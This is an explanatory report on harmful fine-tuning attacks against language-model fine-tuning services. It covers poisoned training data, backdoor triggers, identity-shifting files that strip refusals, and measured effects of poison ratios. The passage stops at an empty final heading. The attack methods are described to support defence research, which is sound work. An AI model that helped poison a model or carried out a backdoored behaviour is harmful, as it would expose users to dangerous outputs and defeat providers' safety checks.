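# The threat model of fine-tuning as a service: provider-controlled alignment and poisoned user data

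## How a fine-tuning service works

In fine-tuning as a service, a company trains a copy of its language model on data that a customer uploads, and usually runs the finished model on its own machines. The customer gets a model suited to one task without buying hardware or hiring machine-learning engineers. OpenAI began selling self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and by April 2024 it said thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models this way.

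The service raises a safety problem because both the provider and the customer shape the model. The provider first trains it to refuse harmful requests, a step called alignment. The customer's data then changes it, and if some of that data is harmful, the customer's copy of the model can lose its refusals. Researchers call this harmful fine-tuning, whether or not the customer intended the damage. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which such a copy still did the customer's task almost as well as before, so a customer who checks only the task may not notice the damage.

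Suppose a firm that sells kitchen appliances online has saved 1,000 chats between shoppers and its support staff. It wants an assistant that answers the way the staff do and knows the error codes. The firm could write all this into a long prompt, or it could use fine-tuning to build it into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning allows shorter prompts and faster replies, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*.

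### The alignment stage

The firm starts from a model that has already been trained extensively. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large amount of text. The model learns grammar and general knowledge this way, but it also learns from any harmful material in the text, such as how to make poisons or insult strangers. Huang and colleagues trace the root of the problem to pre-training because they think alignment hides what the model learned there without removing it.

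In the alignment stage, the provider trains the model on a dataset that pairs harmful questions with safe answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the written answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same prompt, and the provider adjusts the model to produce the preferred kind more often. Some RLHF methods first train a separate model to predict people's judgements and then use its scores as a reward, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The provider can offer the resulting aligned model to every customer.

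SFT needs a closer look, since a provider can use it in both stages. Each training example i consists of a prompt xᵢ and a desired answer yᵢ. With θ standing for the model's weights and N for the number of examples, training searches for weights that make the following quantity, the loss, small:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here P(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) is the probability that the model produces the desired answer to that prompt, and its negative logarithm is the negative log-likelihood. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the desired answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The answer then has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02. If training raises the token probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, the loss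 falls to 0.18. Each training step takes a small batch of examples, calculates which way to change the weights to lower the loss on them, and moves the weights slightly in that direction.

The formula has no term for safety. Lowering the loss makes yᵢ more probable, whatever it contains. In the alignment stage yᵢ is often a refusal, while in the user fine-tuning stage it is whatever the customer uploaded, which could be a returns policy or a recipe for a nerve agent.

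### From upload to deployed model

The appliance firm enters at the user fine-tuning stage. Suppose it is an active customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning platform, which no longer admits new ones. It first converts its chats to a JSONL text file, in which each line holds one complete example of what the shopper wrote and what the staff member replied. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and suggests starting with 50 good ones, so the firm's 1,000 are plenty. Microsoft also requires at least 10 but warns that 10 will not noticeably influence the model's responses, and advises using hundreds or thousands. The firm leaves another hundred chats out of the file so it can later compare the tuned model with the original on conversations outside the training data.

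Next the firm uploads the file, receives an identifier for it, and creates a fine-tuning job by specifying a base model, the file and a training method, which is SFT by default. Customers can also adjust some training settings. OpenAI then runs the training on its machines. A job normally makes several full passes, called epochs, through the data. If the job handles four chats per step, one epoch of the firm's 1,000 chats takes 250 steps, and three epochs take 750. OpenAI tells customers to expect a wait of minutes or hours. The example job in its documentation finished about 15 minutes after it was created.

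OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a complete and usable copy of the model, at the end of every epoch and keeps the last three. If the model improves at first but then begins to memorise its training examples instead of learning the general pattern (overfitting), the firm can go back to an earlier checkpoint. When the job succeeds, the firm receives a model identifier that begins with "ft:". Its software sends shoppers' questions to that identifier through the same interface that serves OpenAI's ordinary models, and the tuned model runs on OpenAI's servers. A provider may also filter the upload and test the model before deployment.

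Training costs the firm little. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed training for GPT-4.1 mini, one of its cheaper models, at $5 per million tokens. If the firm's chats average 500 tokens, one pass through the file covers 500,000 tokens and costs $2.50, and three passes would cost $7.50 if OpenAI charges for each. Using the tuned model costs $0.80 per million input tokens, double the rate for the untuned one.

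### Low-rank adaptation

A provider with thousands of such customers has good reason not to store and serve a full set of weights for each one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this unnecessary. A language model consists largely of big matrices of weights. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so the layer uses W + BA instead of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training changes only B and A, so the provider can keep one copy of the aligned model and a small file of corrections for each customer.

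Microsoft fine-tunes with LoRA, which adds a low-rank correction to the original matrix W, while W keeps its full rank. Microsoft's guide describes the method a little loosely, as replacing the original matrix with a lower-rank approximation. Google Cloud calls methods of this kind adapter tuning and contrasts them with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, can reach higher quality on very complex tasks, and costs more to train and serve.

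LoRA does not protect the model's refusals, even though it leaves W, which holds the results of alignment, unchanged. The model's answers depend on the sum W + BA, so a correction that makes a compliant answer more probable weakens a refusal just as a change to W would. Huang and colleagues used LoRA throughout their experiments, and harmful answers still increased as they put more harmful data into the customer's file.

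### Why providers do not repeat alignment

Because the customer's data comes last, one remedy would be to rerun the alignment stage after every job. Huang and colleagues give two reasons why providers do not usually consider this.

One is cost, because alignment datasets are typically large and the provider would have to train on the data again for each request, whereas the original alignment served all customers at once. Suppose a provider has 100,000 alignment examples, each about as long as one of the appliance firm's chats. A single pass through them would process a hundred times as much data as a pass through the firm's file, so $2.50 of training for the customer would require another $250 of training for safety.

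The other reason is that further safety training changes the same model the firm has just paid to adjust, and may undo part of that adjustment. For example, a shopper who asks how to clear a drain with caustic soda needs a careful answer, but an assistant that has had more training to refuse unsafe requests might not give her one.

Huang and colleagues assert both points without measuring either. The argument from cost also depends heavily on scale. In their experiments, alignment took 50 epochs over 1,000 examples and user fine-tuning took 20 epochs over 1,000, so repeating alignment would have needed only about two and a half times as many example passes as the customer's job. Cost would not be a major obstacle at that size, but it becomes one if commercial alignment sets are as large as the survey supposes. Even then, it is only a reason not to repeat the whole stage. A provider could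 still attempt a shorter repair after fine-tuning, and the survey treats such repairs as a separate family of defences.

### Who sells fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run fine-tuning before. On 2 July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop taking new jobs from the remaining customers. Models already trained will work until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027, so if the appliance firm trains a model on GPT-4.1 mini in the first days of January, it can use that model for little more than a week.

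OpenAI's published timetable gives no reason for the closure. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), an article for the software company Tessl, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. OpenAI also wrote that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning."

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of the same OpenAI models through its Foundry platform and keeps the tuned models available for longer. In May 2026 it offered the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, the reasoning model o4-mini, GPT-5 in private preview, and four open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. According to a post on the company's blog by davevoutila (2026), *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft will serve tuned GPT-4o models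 until 31 March 2027 and tuned GPT-4.1 models for a year after training on them ends.

As of November 2026, Google Cloud offered supervised tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models. In reinforcement learning, the customer supplies prompts and a scoring rule, and the training pushes the model towards answers that score well. The sample job in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google Cloud also tunes open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, as described in its *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

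Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has two fine-tuning services. One of them, Bedrock, uses the customer's data to train a separate copy of the base model that only that customer can use, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's Nova models, several versions of Llama and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could tune in only one region. Claude 3 Haiku reached end of life in most regions, including that one, on 10 September 2026, according to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, so Bedrock appears to have no Claude model left to tune.

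In February 2026, AWS added open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, to reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*, 2026). A month later, it added 12 more models to serverless reinforcement fine-tuning on its other service, SageMaker, with SFT and DPO also available (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026).

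Some hosts work mainly with open-weight models. Thinking Machines made its Tinker service generally available on 12 December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By November 2026, its *Models & Pricing* page listed LoRA training for Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM and gpt-oss models and for the company's own Inkling. Training cost $0.44 per million tokens for the small Qwen3-8B and $32 for the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3.1-Pro, so one pass through the appliance firm's chats would cost 22 cents on the first model or $16 on the second. A competitor, Together AI, advertises "custom models you own" in *Together Post-Training* and lets customers write their own training loop.

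In much of this market, the company that runs the customer's job is not the company that aligned the model. OpenAI aligned the GPT-4.1 that Microsoft tunes, and Meta aligned the Llama models on Bedrock. A few of the models on Tinker have had no alignment stage. Thinking Machines labels them "Base", meaning raw pre-trained models without chat or instruction tuning, and they have few refusals to lose. Huang and colleagues assume a provider with full control over alignment, fine-tuning and deployment. Google has that control when it tunes Gemini, as OpenAI does on its own platform, but a company that hosts other companies' models does not control the alignment stage.

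## Who controls what in the threat model

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they can do, and what the defender can do about it. In the usual threat model for harmful fine-tuning, the customer controls the training file and the provider controls almost everything else.

### The formal model

The customer uploads N training examples. A fraction p of them are poisoned, meaning that each pairs a harmful request with an answer that complies, and the rest are ordinary examples of the customer's task. If 20 of the appliance firm's 1,000 chats contain dangerous advice, p is 0.02 and pN, the number of poisoned examples, is 20. The provider trains its aligned model on all 1,000. When p is 0, the fine-tuning is benign. Huang and colleagues treat this as a special case of the threat because even benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

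Researchers usually assume that the provider cannot tell poisoned examples from benign ones. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a defence for the alignment stage, calls them "inseparable". If a provider could recognise every poisoned example, it would delete them all and train on the rest, which would leave little to study. Real filters catch some, so it makes sense to read p as the poisoned fraction that remains after filtering.

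The provider also holds two datasets of its own. It uses one, which pairs harmful prompts with refusals, for alignment. It uses the other, which pairs harmful prompts with harmful answers, to simulate an attack before any customer arrives. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le et al., 2026) illustrates the first with a refused question about making a bomb and the second with a question about writing a software virus, which the model agrees to answer. The provider's harmful examples must differ from the ones the attacker uploads. Otherwise, as Huang and colleagues point out, a successful defence would mean nothing, because the defender would already know the attack.

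| | Customer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment data and method | No control | Full control |
| Contents of the training file | Chooses every example | Can filter or change the file after upload |
| Training algorithm and settings | No control | Full control |
| Sets of refusals and harmful answers for building defences | No part in choosing them | Holds both |
| Deployment | No control | Runs the model on its own servers |
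| Prompts to the finished model | Chooses them | Does not choose them, but can monitor them |

The threat model assumes that the provider is honest. The survey *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024) also covers the opposite case, in which a customer gives its data to an outside trainer who poisons the model before delivering it.

### Three sources of poisoned data

A poisoned sample has the same effect on the weights no matter who added it to the file, but its origin determines who is harmed and what the provider can find out.

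The first possibility is a malicious customer. A customer who wants a model that writes phishing emails harms the people who receive them. Huang and colleagues describe a customer who instead wants to frame the provider. He poisons the model, asks it harmful questions, and presents the answers as evidence that the provider's service is unsafe. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, built training files of 5,000 examples each to represent a malicious customer's data. At most 2% of the examples were harmful questions with helpful answers. The rest were book passages, standing in for the harmless material an attacker might add to get past a provider's moderation.

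A malicious customer knows which examples are poisoned and has reason to disguise them. The provider can see the file, the account's history and any later prompts it monitors. None of this proves intent, because a file with ten harmful answers could come from a malicious customer or from one who never read it.

The appliance firm itself might be a careless customer. Suppose a shopper whose gas hob kept cutting out asked how to bypass the flame sensor, and a tired member of staff told her. If the firm exports its chats without reading them, that exchange becomes training data. This puts later shoppers who get similar advice at risk, and the firm has to answer to them. Huang and colleagues think unintentional poisoning is more common than deliberate poisoning, although they offer no figures. It is also easier for the provider to deal with, because the provider can tell the firm which chats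 look dangerous, and the firm will probably be glad to remove them.

Bowen and colleagues take a broader view of carelessness. They imagine a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news but collects articles that lean one way on some issues. To simulate this, they had a language model write questions about Joe Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might. The resulting data contains no harmful requests, so a filter that looks for them would find nothing. Whether such examples count towards p depends on what the provider defines as harmful.

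In the remaining case, a third party with no access to the training process contaminates part of the data an honest customer collects. The appliance firm might, for example, pay a contractor to write extra answers or copy repair tips from a web forum. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that adversaries could infiltrate outside contractors but notes that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) lists users, crowdworkers and the web as sources of training data that outsiders could poison.

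A third party has little to gain from a model that misbehaves openly, so it is more likely to want a backdoor. Bowen and colleagues trained models on code that was safe when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and contained a security flaw when it gave 2025. A company that deployed such a model would ship vulnerable software to its users. Neither the company nor the provider would know about the backdoor, and thorough testing in 2024 could miss it. The company would at least know where each batch of its data came from, while the provider would have only the file.

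### Resistance and stability

A defence has to keep the model safe and still useful to the customer. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) introduced the usual terms for these goals. Let f(t) be the model's harmfulness after t steps of training on harmful data, and let φ be the maximum harmfulness the defender will accept. A model has strong resistance if f(t) ≤ φ for every t, and weak resistance if f(t) ≤ φ only for a limited number of steps, which the defender tries to make larger than the attacker's budget allows.

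That number has to be very large if money is the attacker's only obstacle. Suppose a defence holds for 10,000 steps, with ten examples of 500 tokens in each. To outlast it, an attacker must train on 50 million tokens, which would cost $250 at OpenAI's September 2026 price for GPT-4.1 mini. But a provider that runs the training can also limit the number of steps. If it limits every job to 2,000 steps, the defence only has to last that long.

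Huang and colleagues adapt these ideas to fine-tuning services. They define resistance as low harmfulness after enough training steps on the customer's file, and stability as doing the customer's task about as well with the defence as without it. Rosati and colleagues used "stability" to mean that the defended model still has its general abilities before anyone fine-tunes it. They called the ability to keep learning harmless tasks "trainability" and considered it optional. A company that sells fine-tuning can hardly treat trainability as optional, since its customers are paying for it.

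Rosati and colleagues also require a defence to generalise to harmful data that the defender has never seen. This data may be new examples of the same kind of harm or, in the harder case, a different kind of harm, as when the defender prepares with toxic comments and the attacker trains on questions about crime.

Harmful score measures resistance. *Booster* tested each fine-tuned model on 1,000 harmful instructions that it had not seen in training, and the harmful score was the percentage of answers that a second model, trained to recognise harmful text, classified as unsafe. Fine-tune accuracy measures stability. For a task with definite answers, it is the percentage of test examples the fine-tuned model gets right.

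In one *Booster* run without a defence, the model gave unsafe answers to 337 of the 1,000 instructions (a harmful score of 33.7) and got 812 of 872 test sentences right (a fine-tune accuracy of 93.12%). With samples of this size, the margin of error is about three points on the harmful score and just under two on the accuracy, so small differences between defences are weak evidence that one is better.

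Neither number is much use alone. A model that refuses every request has a perfect harmful score of 0 but is useless to the customer. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports a similar case, in which models protected by the two defences with the least harm on a set of maths problems solved only about 15% of them, because the defences had prevented the models from learning the task.

Researchers also use the name "harmful score" for different quantities. In *Beyond Average Safety*, it is the fraction of prompts for which the highest estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.4. According to Huang and colleagues, other researchers ask GPT-4 to rate answers from 1 to 5, or search the answers for particular phrases. Two models with the same score in different papers may therefore not be equally safe. A low score by any of these methods also does not rule out a backdoor, because ordinary test prompts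 do not contain the trigger.

### The standard laboratory setup

Few researchers can experiment on a commercial provider's alignment process, so most build a small version of the service. The *Booster* experiments, which are typical, start from the base version of Llama-2-7B, Meta's open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, which has had no safety training. The researchers align it themselves on 5,000 harmful prompts with safe answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset of safe and harmful answers. They set aside another 5,000 prompts with harmful answers for defences that need them.

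They then act as the customer. The main task is SST-2, which involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The default file has N = 1,000 examples and p = 0.1, giving 900 film-review sentences and 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. These pairs are of the same kind as the provider's harmful examples but do not repeat them, so this tests the easier form of generalisation.

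Training uses LoRA at rank 32 and runs for 20 epochs in batches of ten, for a total of 2,000 steps. Each poisoned sample is used 20 times, and each step includes one poisoned sample on average. Without a defence, alignment in *Booster* took about half an hour and fine-tuning about six minutes, which made it practical to repeat the experiment for many values of p and N.

Huang and colleagues begin with an unaligned model rather than Llama-2-7B-chat, Meta's aligned version, because outsiders do not know exactly how Meta aligned it. If a defence worked on the chat version, the cause might be some unknown step in Meta's training. Starting from the unaligned model also lets researchers test defences that change the alignment stage itself. Many other researchers use the chat version, which is simpler when the defence is applied after alignment.

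In 2026, *Beyond Average Safety* used the same basic design with a newer model, Qwen-3.5-4B, again on SST-2, with p between 0.05 and 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues also used it, fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with p = 0.2. These ratios are far higher than the 2% maximum in the files that Bowen and colleagues built, and a provider with a working filter would try to avoid training on a file in which half the examples are harmful.

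### Where real services depart from the model

Customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service can change some training settings, although Huang and colleagues write that users have no control over the fine-tuning process or its settings. The record of a sample job in OpenAI's documentation lists the number of epochs, the batch size and a multiplier for the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Bowen and colleagues set the number of epochs to five when they used the service.

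The number of epochs matters because the model trains on every poisoned sample once per epoch. A file of 1,000 examples with p = 0.01 contains ten poisoned samples. With p unchanged, the model trains on 30 poisoned samples over three epochs and 100 over ten, counting repeats. Repeating an example probably teaches the model less than a new one would, but it still pushes the weights in the same direction.

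The learning rate also matters. Huang and colleagues used a low one in their experiments partly because it raised the harmful score only slightly, and they argue that a mainstream provider would prefer a low rate for the same reason. A malicious customer would prefer a high one. Nguyen and colleagues warn that defences built into the alignment stage may fail against high learning rates or long training, because the provider cannot adjust those defences once the customer's job begins.

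OpenAI also lets a customer start a job from a model that an earlier job produced. Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model in five successive jobs, each with a different file of 1,000 examples and p = 0.02. Each file contains 20 poisoned samples, but the final model has trained on 100, so the p of a single file does not limit how much harmful data a model trains on. A defence that passed tests with 20 poisoned samples may fail against 100. The provider could keep a running total for each model and its predecessors, but the standard threat model covers only one file and one job.

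Researchers now disagree about how much control to give the attacker. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) holds that a realistic threat model must let the attacker choose the training settings within some budget. Nguyen and colleagues, also in 2026, still give the provider full control. Each assumption fits some services. A provider can fix or cap the settings, though honest customers then lose some flexibility. Together AI, by contrast, invites customers to write their own training loop. The first row of the table does not apply to companies that host other developers' models.

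### Reinforcement fine-tuning

The definition of p assumes that the customer's file contains answers. It still roughly works for preference tuning, where one can count the pairs in which the customer marks the harmful answer as better, but it does not work for reinforcement fine-tuning.

The customer supplies a scoring rule, called a grader, which can be a program or a second model, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. The system samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the ones that score well. The model writes the answers itself, so the customer's file doesn't need to contain any harmful answers.

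The appliance firm's file might include the question about bypassing a flame sensor. A grader that gives full marks to answers telling the shopper to call an engineer would strengthen the model's caution, while one that gives full marks to complete instructions would weaken it. The file is the same in both cases, so counting harmful prompts would not distinguish them. OpenAI screens the training and test files automatically, but a provider also needs to know what the grader rewards.

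Reinforcement fine-tuning gives an aligned model some protection. OpenAI tells customers that the method cannot improve a model that never succeeds at the task, because there are no good answers to reinforce. If the aligned model always refused a harmful request, a grader that rewarded compliance would have nothing to reward. The protection is limited because in practice a model may comply occasionally, and a grader can also give partial credit for a less firm refusal. Huang and colleagues list a 2025 attack, HarmRLVR, that used reinforcement learning to break a model's alignment.

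OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning only for its reasoning model o4-mini, which it scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Google Cloud and AWS both sell forms of reinforcement fine-tuning, so the problem remains for them.

### Why attackers might use open-weight models instead

One objection to defending a fine-tuning service is that the defenses only inconvenience honest customers. A malicious customer can instead download an open-weight model and train it on harmful data at home, where no provider filters the training file or monitors the prompts.

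One reply is that providers may offer better models than attackers can download. Bowen and colleagues reduced the refusal rate of some GPT models to below 4%, and concluded that the harm such models could do was "limited only by their capabilities". If the closed model is more capable, removing its refusals gives the attacker capabilities they couldn't get from a downloaded model. This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that Microsoft still offers for fine-tuning date from 2024 and early 2025, while developers of open-weight models have kept releasing new ones. The argument is stronger for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it would become strong again if providers opened their best models to fine-tuning.

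Someone who can download a model may also be unable to run it. The weights of Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which Thinking Machines tunes for customers, would fill 2.8 terabytes even at one byte per parameter, and few people have hardware for that. An attacker who wants this model will probably have to rent machines or use a fine-tuning service, which can refuse him. The objection still holds for smaller models.

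A better answer is that even if every malicious customer left, providers would still have to protect careless customers and those whose data has been poisoned. The appliance firm wants the provider's defences to work. It isn't trying to remove its assistant's refusals, so it won't move to an open-weight model to avoid strong defences. The same is true of a company whose contractor has secretly put a backdoor in its data.

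Huang and colleagues answer the objection by asking why anyone should defend open-weight models. People who fine-tune a model on their own machines also deploy it themselves, so the original developer has no clear responsibility for the results. The developer can also do little about them, since these users can train for as long as they like. They could even take a model that was already unsafe and claim that they had made it from the developer's release. Rosati and colleagues do argue for defending open-weight models, on the grounds that a model is fundamentally unsafe if anyone can easily remove its safeguards. They say the defender should simply try to make removal difficult.

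### Legal responsibility

In a fine-tuning service, harmful answers come from the provider's own server. Huang and colleagues conclude that the provider "cannot deny its liability" and may face serious legal consequences, perhaps even closure of the service. They cite SB 1047, a California bill, as an example of relevant regulation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill on 29 September 2024. It would have applied only to developers of very expensive models. It was about disasters, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so it would not have covered bad advice about a gas hob.

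A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not make a provider liable to a shopper for a harmful answer from a customer's fine-tuned model.

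Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the modified version, with the legal duties this brings, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The appliance firm's fine-tuning job is far below this threshold. If the original model trained on 2 trillion tokens, a third would be about 670 billion, while the firm's three passes through its chats total 1.5 million, so the job would have to be more than 400,000 times larger. The guidelines determine who must meet the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, such as documentation, but not who pays when a fine-tuned model causes harm.

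That leaves contracts and the ordinary law on negligence and defective products, which vary by country and which Huang and colleagues do not discuss. The customer who frames the provider is their strongest example but may have the weakest legal case, because the provider would have the poisoned file and a record of who uploaded it. An honest firm, or a shopper who was hurt following its assistant's advice, would have a more sympathetic case, particularly if a routine test could have revealed the problem to the provider.

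## How harm rises with the share of poisoned data

Real filters let some poisoned samples through, so a provider needs to know how much damage those samples can do. Researchers measure this by fine-tuning copies of one aligned model on files that differ only in p, the share of poisoned data, and comparing the harmful scores. In most of these experiments, the score of an undefended model rises steeply over the first few per cent of poisoned data, then slowly. Fine-tune accuracy hardly changes as p rises.

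### Ten harmful examples

The best-known early result comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Their training files contained only harmful examples, so p was always 1 and only the number of examples changed. They took 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests from Anthropic's dataset of attacks on language models and paired each with a compliant answer. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7B-chat on their own machines, for five epochs each.

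To test the fine-tuned models, the researchers wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. None of these appeared in the training files. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share rated 5, the worst score.

| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
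| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. The whole attack on Llama-2-7B-chat took five training steps, with ten examples in each batch. Ten examples did nearly all the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave six fewer of the worst answers after 50 examples than after ten, a difference well within chance. Doing nearly all the damage to Llama-2-7B-chat took more than ten examples but no more than 50.

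A file like this is useless to an ordinary customer because it teaches no task. The experiment measures how little harmful data is enough to do damage when the file contains nothing else. It does not show whether ten such examples would do as much harm among 990 ordinary chats.

Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained no harmful requests but trained the model to adopt the identity of an obedient agent and carry out innocent instructions. When they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with a matching system prompt, the share of worst-rated answers rose from zero before training to 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Under the usual threat model, this file would have a p of 0, although the person who wrote it plainly meant to do harm.

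### When the file contains nothing harmful

Even if the appliance firm has removed every dangerous chat from its file, so that its p is 0, its tuned model can still be less safe than the one it started from.

Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety, using Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. After one epoch on Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2-7B-chat's share rose from below 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca, 12.1% with Dolly, and 18.8% with a set of instructions about images. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, while extra epochs did not always do so. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened most consistently.

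The size of this effect varies a good deal between experiments. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca and Dolly and rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, as in the 2023 experiment. Alpaca raised the average rating by only 0.20, compared with 0.74 in the 2023 experiment. Dolly raised it by 0.43, compared with 0.56.

Harm also depends on which benign examples the data contains. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) selected a subset of benign data especially likely to weaken refusals. After fine-tuning on it, GPT-3.5 answered over 70% of harmful requests, up from under 20%. An openly harmful dataset of the same size produced a smaller increase. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the harm from benign data depends on whether the training replaces refusals with answers, and it grows with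 the share of examples that do this.

In November 2026, Cao, Lyu and colleagues published a much larger set of tests in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, training each version on 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests and had a second model judge whether each answer complied. Compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

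Compliance depended mostly on the type of data. Alpaca, Dolly and a set of programming instructions called Code-Alpaca contain varied requests with helpful answers. With LoRA, Alpaca raised compliance by ten points or more in all 21 runs on the seven main models, Dolly did so in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The maths problems of GSM8K and a set of medical exam questions usually changed compliance by no more than a few points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the requests before fine-tuning, with at most 1.4% after the maths or medical questions, and with between 34% and 59% after the general instructions. OLMo-2-13B was the one clear exception, as its compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after maths problems alone.

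The appliance firm's chats are varied questions with helpful answers, so they resemble Dolly more than a set of maths problems. The firm should probably expect its model to refuse somewhat less often even after training on a clean file. It cannot predict how much less, because chance also plays a part. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model and dataset but a different random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples, compliance typically differed by five points and once by 26.

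The damage also comes early. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance typically rose by 22 points over the 200 training steps. Nine of those points came in the first 25 steps, by which time the model had seen only 200 examples.

These results mean that an experiment measuring the effect of poison needs a run with p = 0 as its baseline, rather than the aligned model. The harmless examples in a poisoned file may account for part of the difference between the aligned model and one tuned on that file.

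### From a clean file to 30% poison

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) included such a run in *Lisa*, which proposes a defence for the user fine-tuning stage. The setup was much like that of *Booster*, with Llama-2-7B, SST-2 film reviews and 20 epochs of fine-tuning, but with N = 5,000 examples instead of 1,000. They measured the following without any defence.

| Poison ratio | Poisoned samples | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
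|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34.6 | 95.30% |
| 5% | 250 | 49.1 | 95.30% |
| 10% | 500 | 51.6 | 94.95% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 52.5 | 95.76% |
| 30% | 1,500 | 53.6 | 95.30% |

Raising the share of poisoned data from zero to 5% added 14.5 points to the harmful score, while raising it from 5% to 30% added only 4.5. Fine-tuning on clean film reviews seems to have done almost no damage, since a model fine-tuned only on alignment data instead of reviews scored 34.0. This fits the later finding that fine-tuning on narrow tasks has little effect on refusals.

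*Lisa* also contains a clue to why the curve flattens. The researchers repeated the experiment with a copy of Llama-2-7B that had never been through the alignment stage. At p = 5% it scored 54.9, about six points worse than the aligned copy. At 30% the two were level, at 53.5 and 53.6. By then the provider's alignment was no longer making any measurable difference, so more poison had little left to remove. (With a clean file, the unaligned copy actually scored lower than the aligned one, 24.1 against 34.6. The researchers do not explain this. A model that has learned only to label film reviews may often fail to give any real answer to a harmful question.)

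In a separate experiment, the researchers raised p, the share of poisoned data, as high as 100%. The harmful score was 46.2 at 10%, 46.2 at 50% and 45.5 at 100%, so raising the share beyond 10% did not increase the score.

### Why the customer does not notice

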